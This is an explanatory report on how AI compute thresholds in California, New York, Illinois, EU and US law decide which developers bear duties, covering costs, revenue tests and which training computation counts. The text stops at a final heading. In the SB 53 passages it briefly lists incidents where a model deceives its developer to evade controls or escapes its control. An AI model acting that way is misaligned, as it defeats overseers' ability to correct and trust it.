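# Which businesses an AI compute threshold reaches, and why most fall below it

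## What a compute threshold measures and why laws use one

An AI compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer that uses more than that number to train a model takes on legal duties. Typically it must tell a regulator about the model, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and the European Union's is 10^25. Only a small group of developers that train very large models come near either figure.

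A firm that only uses AI is outside these rules. A retailer that buys a chatbot for its website trains no model, and neither does a law office that subscribes to a service for summarising contracts. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model of the required size. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing threshold regimes, finds that all of them start from the number of operations used in training and that none attaches a duty to running a finished model. Other rules, such as those on privacy or discrimination in hiring, still apply to firms that only use AI, however few operations went into the software.

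### Operations and operations per second

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits with an exponent, as in 3 × 10^8. American definitions also count integer operations, which work on whole numbers, while the EU's mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer the wider wording because AI training may not always use floating-point arithmetic.

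Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or machine runs. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

Heim and Koessler work the sum for one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so a week of work at that speed comes to:

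312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Two such chips would perform the same total computation in half a week, and one chip at half the speed would take two weeks. The threshold applies to that total. In practice, chips run well below their top speed during training, so the work takes longer than this calculation suggests.

The exponents make the legal thresholds look closer together than they are. Raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23, the lower threshold that a US order once set for biological models. The costs below are based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, which assumes that a more recent Nvidia chip, the H100, rents for $1.80 an hour. They call that price optimistic, and their estimate leaves out staff and all the experiments before the final run. The cost for 10^23 is their estimate scaled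 down in proportion.

| Training compute | Time on one A100 at top speed | Chip rental for the final run | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | about 10 years | $70,000 | Executive Order 14110, biological models (revoked) |
| 10^25 | about 1,000 years | $7 million | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | about 10,000 years | $70 million | Executive Order 14110, general models (revoked); SB 53 |

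For comparison, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP across all stages of training for a language model from a smaller developer. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, took about 235,000 chip-hours on A100 chips running at 21% of their top speed. The EU's threshold is about 175 times the total for all stages, and California's is about 1,750 times that total.

Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute for notable models at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute increases tenfold in roughly twenty months. They are not very concerned about the lack of a standard measurement method, partly because an error of a factor of two matters little when the largest training runs double in size every six months. Such an error could matter a good deal to a developer just below a threshold.

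### The stages of a model's life

The thresholds discussed here mostly concern foundation models. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A program that only spots faulty welds in photographs is not a foundation model, however much compute its training used. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

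Training such a model begins with pre-training, which builds its general knowledge. In this stage, the training process uses a very large and varied body of text, images or other data to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. The developer, or a customer with access to the model, can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as a hospital's radiology reports. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the better ones. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check on whether code runs or a sum is right. Laws and scholars differ on how much of this later training belongs in the total.

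Inference is the use of a finished model, as when someone types a question and the model computes a reply. One reply takes far less compute than a training run. But a popular model answers so many requests that inference can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. A company could therefore spend an enormous amount on AI computing and still have a training compute of zero, if it spent it all on inference with a model it bought.

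### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

Lawmakers worry about models that might, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or automate attacks on computer networks. Regulators could look for these models by testing what each one can do, but a model can only be tested once it exists, by which time the developer has spent the money and thieves may already have had a chance to copy it. There is also no agreed standard for testing, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer who knows which test determines a model's legal status can train the model to get a convenient score. Thorough testing is also expensive, and requiring it for every model would impose that expense even on developers the law means to leave alone.

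Training compute has these problems in a milder form or not at all. The case for its relevance rests on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. More compute, with data and model size to match, brings a lower loss. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, though this link is looser than the one between compute and loss. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how tests are scored. Either way, a developer who trains at a new scale cannot be sure beforehand what the model will be able to do, which is a reason to look closely at the largest models.

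The risk a model poses depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself, as well as on its capabilities. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk.

A compute threshold is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, from its design and the amount of data. Large developers do this anyway, since a leading run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and they need to know how many to book. The EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its head, likewise note that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Duties can therefore begin early, and a developer can have security in place during training.

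Outsiders could also check the figure. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and they could use those records to estimate a customer's total compute without seeing its data or the design of its model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of confirming them.

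Cost is the reason that matters most to ordinary businesses. The cost of compute rises in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold spares anyone without a great deal of money. The rental prices in the table are minimum costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and researchers have estimated the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at between $70 million and $290 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that basing rules on compute keeps the burden on industry low, because only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so only once or twice a year. The California Legislature had the same aim, and its findings in SB 53 refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

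This protection weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that rate held, a $7 million training run would cost about $700,000 seven years later. The threshold would gradually cover developers that its drafters meant to leave out.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only as an "initial filter" to separate the great majority of models, which regulators can leave alone, from the few that deserve a closer look. Developers of those few notify the regulator, test their models and assess the risks, and the results determine which safeguards the law should require. Some precautions, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, can apply as soon as it crosses the threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if the model proves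 harmless.

This follows a general rule of regulation that a rougher measure should trigger a lighter duty. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union. A platform that large warrants a check whether or not it has harmed anyone.

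*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53's findings draw on, is more guarded. It advises against using training compute alone and concludes that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as an easy first screen. It also says compute may still be the most attractive measure of its type, because the alternatives are hard to calibrate across developers. This agreement between a defence of thresholds and a rather sceptical review carries some weight, but it rests mostly on reasoning about the alternatives, not on experience. When Heim and Koessler wrote, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

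### Executive Order 14110

The first compute threshold in government policy was in the United States' Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how they protected those parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to find dangerous behaviour.

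Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security". A company could dispute at length whether its model met the last condition, which made a numerical threshold useful. Until the Secretary settled on technical conditions, the order applied the reporting duty to any model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. A separate test applied to large computing clusters.

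The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised biology models need far less compute than general ones, about a hundred times less according to Heim and Koessler. They were unsure that the lower threshold made sense, because researchers know less about scaling laws in biology, data quality seems to matter more there, and a low threshold brings many more developers into scope. By July 2024, one model was estimated to have crossed it.

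The order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP was aimed at future models. It was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, so it covered no existing model when the order was issued. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP to include the leading models of the time. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment.

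The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 orders and memoranda he revoked that day.

Compute thresholds now appear in state and EU law. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, while the American order was still in force. California's legislature passed a bill with a 10^26 threshold that same year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the order's wording, "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

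## The thresholds in force and under proposal

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and all three use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of its developer's size. The European Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties than systemic risk does.

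| Rule | Training compute | Kind of model | Company-size test | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Foundation model | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Release and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Foundation model | Same as California | Same, and large developers register with the state | January 1, 2027 |
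| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Foundation model | Same as California | Same as New York, and large developers pay for a yearly audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | General-purpose model | None | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23, as an indication | Model that generates language, or images or video from text | None | Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025 |

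### California: who counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later training by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has started to, and who has used or intends to use that much compute. The law therefore covers a company from the first day of a training run planned at 3 × 10^26 operations, when the run has used almost no compute. The California Department of Technology publishes these definitions on its website and must review them every year.

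A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The test counts revenue from every line of business, not only AI. Profit and money raised from investors do not count.

This revenue test came late in the bill's passage. The version of July 8, 2025 defined a "large developer" by compute alone. For a hearing on July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding a $100 million revenue test, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". At that time, nearly all of the bill's duties applied to large developers, so a company with revenue below $100 million would have had almost none.

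By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for a hearing on September 11, lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also created lighter duties for developers that reach the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold.

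The final law reduced the duties of some companies and added duties for others. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the July amendments but has only the lighter set under the final law. The July version would not have covered a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue, which now has to publish a basic report on each frontier model it releases and tell the state about serious incidents.

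Legislators also limited the bill's duties to models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations, so a large developer's smaller models fall outside the law. They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

They also changed who can adjust the thresholds. The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the Legislature, the first due by January 1, 2027. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. The Department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026.

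### What California requires of every frontier developer

An online archive of AI laws holds the full text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Before or when a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report. For a developer below the revenue line, the report contains only basic facts:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
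- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Developers usually publish a technical summary, often called a model card or system card, with each new model. A card that includes these facts satisfies the requirement.

The duty to produce a transparency report begins when a developer "deploys" a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer that keeps a frontier model for its own staff therefore does not have to produce a report, though its other duties still apply.

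One of those is to report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
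- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition.

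"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A chatbot that gives customers wrong prices falls outside this definition, even if the errors cost the business money.

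Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations.

### What California requires only of large developers

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, under ten headings, how it deals with catastrophic risk. The company has to explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and what safeguards it then applies. It must also cover its use of outside testers, its protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no safety standard for any of this, but a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published.

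The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers must also use their transparency reports to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. They must also give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company.

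### Passing one test and failing the other

The revenue test matters only to a company that has already met the compute test, as these invented examples show. The examples apply in both New York and Illinois, which define revenue and affiliates the same way.

| Company | Operations used for its largest model | Revenue in the previous year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that trains a small model of its own | 5 × 10^22 | $20 billion | No duties |
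| AI start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $90 million | Lighter duties |
| AI laboratory owned by a retail group | 2 × 10^26 | $10 million, with $8 billion for the whole group | All duties |
| Established AI developer | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | All duties |

The bank would have no obligations under these laws even if its revenue were a hundred times as large. The laboratory has less revenue than the start-up, but it has to add its owner's revenue to its own. A minority investor that does not control the developer is not an affiliate, so its revenue is not counted.

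The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company's status can change each January. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. If its revenue falls to $450 million in 2027, it loses that status in 2028 but remains a frontier developer.

A new company can also raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above the threshold and have only the lighter duties, because it has no revenue yet. A company doesn't necessarily need $500 million in revenue to pay for a 10^26 run either. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for the final run would cost about $70 million. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

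### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the act with California's law.

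The changes affected who the law covers. An earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included any model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which trains an often smaller model to reproduce a larger one's behaviour. Training a distilled model can take far fewer than 10^26 operations. The final law has neither the cost test nor the distillation rule.

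Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

New York's current definitions, in the State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), set the threshold at "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" and otherwise follow California's almost word for word. The law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

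The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides duties in the same way as California's law. Every frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. The deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has.

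New York also requires large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay a share of the office's running costs.

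The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The act does not define a "large frontier model", but it requires the disclosure only from large frontier developers. The most natural reading is therefore that the penalty does not apply to a business that only runs another company's model, even though such a business could be said to deploy or operate it.

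Smaller frontier developers have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause that sets penalties of up to $3 million covers only large frontier developers. A company with $90 million in revenue that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would break the law by failing to make these reports, but could not be fined under that clause.

The state office can also make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so duties in New York could grow without a new statute.

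The office opened registration on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue for the larger penalties, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

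### Illinois

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its compute threshold is also 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which appears as "1026" in copies without superscript formatting. Its revenue test and definition of a foundation model match those of the other two states.

The definition of a frontier developer differs slightly between states. California and New York cover a person who "intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, while Illinois covers one who trains a frontier model, or starts to, "using computing power that meets" the specification. The Illinois wording is less explicit about a run that has started but is still below the threshold. A developer planning a run that would reach the threshold would be unwise to rely on this difference, particularly if it also operates in California or New York.

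The main addition is that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements, and examines its internal controls. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

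The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Registration begins that day, but the duty to publish a framework and the first audits begin a year later. The sections on transparency reports and incident reports give no later date, so they apply from the start of 2027.

| Requirement | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
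| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

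As in New York, the Illinois clause on civil penalties of up to $3 million names only large frontier developers.

### The European Union's 10^25 presumption

Under the American laws, a model that crosses the threshold is a frontier model. Crossing the EU's threshold creates a presumption that the provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) can contest. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

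The Commission can also act on its own initiative, or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts, to designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute used. Staying below 10^25 FLOP therefore gives a provider less certainty than staying below 10^26 gives a developer in California.

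A provider has to notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out. The second date can come months earlier. If a company commits in March to a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that will cross the threshold in August, its two weeks start in March.

The provider can then argue that its model does not belong in the category. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The state laws described above do not allow this argument. In California, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model however poorly it performs.

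Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These duties add to those for all general-purpose models and have applied since August 2, 2025. They do not depend on revenue, so a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP has the same core duties as one of the world's largest companies.

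The EU's figure is also easier to change than California's. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "initial threshold" that can change over time. Article 51 lets the Commission amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission's text of *Article 51* includes changes to the AI Act up to July 27, 2026.

### The EU's 10^23 indication

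The AI Act also imposes lighter duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk. Under Article 53, these providers generally have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act defines these models by what they can do and gives no compute figure for them.

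The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on July 18, 2025, give an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or generate images or video from text. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22 FLOP, so the final version covers fewer models.

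Neither part settles whether a model is general-purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's guide, explains that a model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. A model below the figure may still qualify if it is general enough and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. EngGPT2, the smaller developer's language model, took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is 43% below the figure. But it generates language, which the Commission regards as a strong sign of generality, so its developer could not safely rely on the compute figure alone.

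According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller or more efficient version of a model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. They generally become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

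Training a model with 10^23 operations costs roughly $70,000 in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's prices. This is the only threshold in these rules that a medium-sized business could plausibly reach by training a model from scratch. A company that trains its own language model and offers it in Europe may therefore have to prepare documentation, even though its model is far below the other thresholds.

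### South Korea and the US Congress

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The government set that level at 10^26 FLOP.

The US Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. Its members have proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Great American AI Act, but these bills' tests for coverage could change before any vote.

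The state laws already allow for a federal law. If Congress adopted its own definition of a frontier model, California's Department of Technology would have to recommend matching it to the extent that doing so fit SB 53's purposes. All three states also let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least substantially equivalent to their own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also required independent audits.

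## Which computation counts, and whose it is

Before comparing a model with a legal threshold, a developer has to decide which operations to add up. The main training run counts, but the developer may also have used another model to write training data, abandoned runs halfway, or kept adjusting the model after release. Many businesses also start from a model that another company trained, and they need to know whether that company's computation counts toward their own total.

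One sentence of California's SB 53 sets out which computation counts. In the EU, a recital of the AI Act describes this in general terms, and an annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines covers particular cases.

### What the two texts include

As the California Department of Technology quotes it, SB 53 counts the first training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore can't stay below 10^26 operations by counting only the first stage of training. If pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

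The count "shall include" these things, which leaves open whether it includes anything else. SB 53 does not explain when a modification is "material", and it does not mention synthetic data (training data that a model generates), failed runs, experiments or distillation. New York's definition has the same gaps.

The EU's description is wider. Recital 111 covers whatever a developer does before release to make the model more capable, and its examples include fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pre-training. The Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

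That wide count applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the 10^23 figure, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A company checking whether its model is general-purpose can therefore leave out the operations it used to generate training data.

| Computation | SB 53 | EU, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
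| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, but not the training of a separate reward model |
| Generating synthetic training data | Silent | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Failed runs and experiments | Silent | No, if people only learn from them |
| Training a small model on a larger one's outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Training the larger model in that case | Silent | No |
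| Testing a model | Silent | No |
| Serving users | No | No |

### Later training and new versions

The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and treats whatever the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model's development. If a provider launches a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^23 with each quarterly update, the third update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, and the model crosses the systemic-risk threshold months after its launch. The Commission therefore expects providers that start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

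This goes further than the recital, which refers only to work before deployment. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the law.

Under SB 53, operations also accumulate when a developer builds each new version of a model on the last one. The count restarts at zero if the developer trains a replacement from scratch.

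Some developers make a new model by averaging or merging the parameters of two existing ones, which takes very little computation. The EU guidelines require the provider of the new model to include the compute that went into the original models. Merging separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP would give a total of at least 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, although neither model reached it alone.

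Reinforcement learning is harder to classify than it looks in the table. The model may generate many answers for each adjustment to its parameters, using the same kind of computation as when it serves a customer. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating these answers. The Commission's general rule would include it too, because the answers help to improve the model. It is less clear whether the narrower count for 10^23 includes it, since a developer could argue that generating an answer contributes only indirectly to an update.

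### Synthetic data and abandoned work

The EU counts computation broadly, so a provider includes the operations it used to generate private training data, even for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the computation for all 100 counts because the developer needed them to find those 10.

The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public data. As worded, the exclusion applies regardless of who generated the data, so a provider could generate a dataset, publish it, and leave out the compute used to make it.

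In California, the treatment of synthetic data could decide whether the law applies at all. Consider an invented developer with these totals:

- pre-training: 8 × 10^25 operations
- fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: 1.3 × 10^25
- generating synthetic data: 1.5 × 10^25

Counting the operations used to generate the synthetic data raises the model's total from 9.3 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, to 1.08 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. The developer could argue that generating data comes before training and is not part of it. A regulator could answer that SB 53's list is not exhaustive and that the data was generated only to train the model, so a cautious developer would count those operations.

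The EU guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans". If a team runs twenty small experiments to find the best settings for a large run, none of them would count. A failed data-generation experiment wouldn't count either, if the team discards the results. Rejected samples from a successful batch do count, so a provider needs records that separate them from the results of failed experiments.

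The guidelines do not specifically discuss a training run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Under their general rule, the operations that produced the saved copy count, because the final model builds on them. The operations between that save and the crash probably do not count, because the crash destroyed their results.

SB 53 refers to "the original training run". The singular suggests that the phrase covers the run that produced the model and not earlier attempts whose parameters the developer threw away, but the act does not settle the point.

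### Distillation and serving users

In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". The EU guidelines count the compute used to train the student and, under the wide count, the compute the teacher used to generate private training data. They don't count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating its outputs took 2 × 10^23 and training the student took 3 × 10^24. The student's total is then 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, even though the teacher's training compute is five times the threshold.

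Lawyers have read the guidelines differently. Technology's Legal Edge counts the FLOP used to create the original model towards the total for a distilled or quantised version. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it takes less computing power to run. Including the original's FLOP makes sense for a quantised model, which inherits the original's parameters. For a distilled model, it seems to conflict with the annex, which expressly lists the training of parent models among the things a provider may leave out. The difference may arise because the Commission takes a broad view of a model's life, under which a provider's own distilled version could count as the same model as its parent.

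SB 53 does not mention distillation. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Lawfare), identifies this omission as one of two main ambiguities in the definition of a frontier model. A developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a student with similar capabilities and release only the student, which might be below 10^26. Curl suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's compute. A developer whose teacher passed 10^26 would already be a frontier developer, but it would avoid the duty to publish a transparency report for the student.

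Computation used to serve users doesn't count toward either total. The guidelines don't address cases where a developer later uses its model's replies to customers as training data.

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) warn that training and deployment are becoming harder to distinguish. Newer training methods rely heavily on the kind of computation once used only to run a model after training.

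### Proposals for a stricter count

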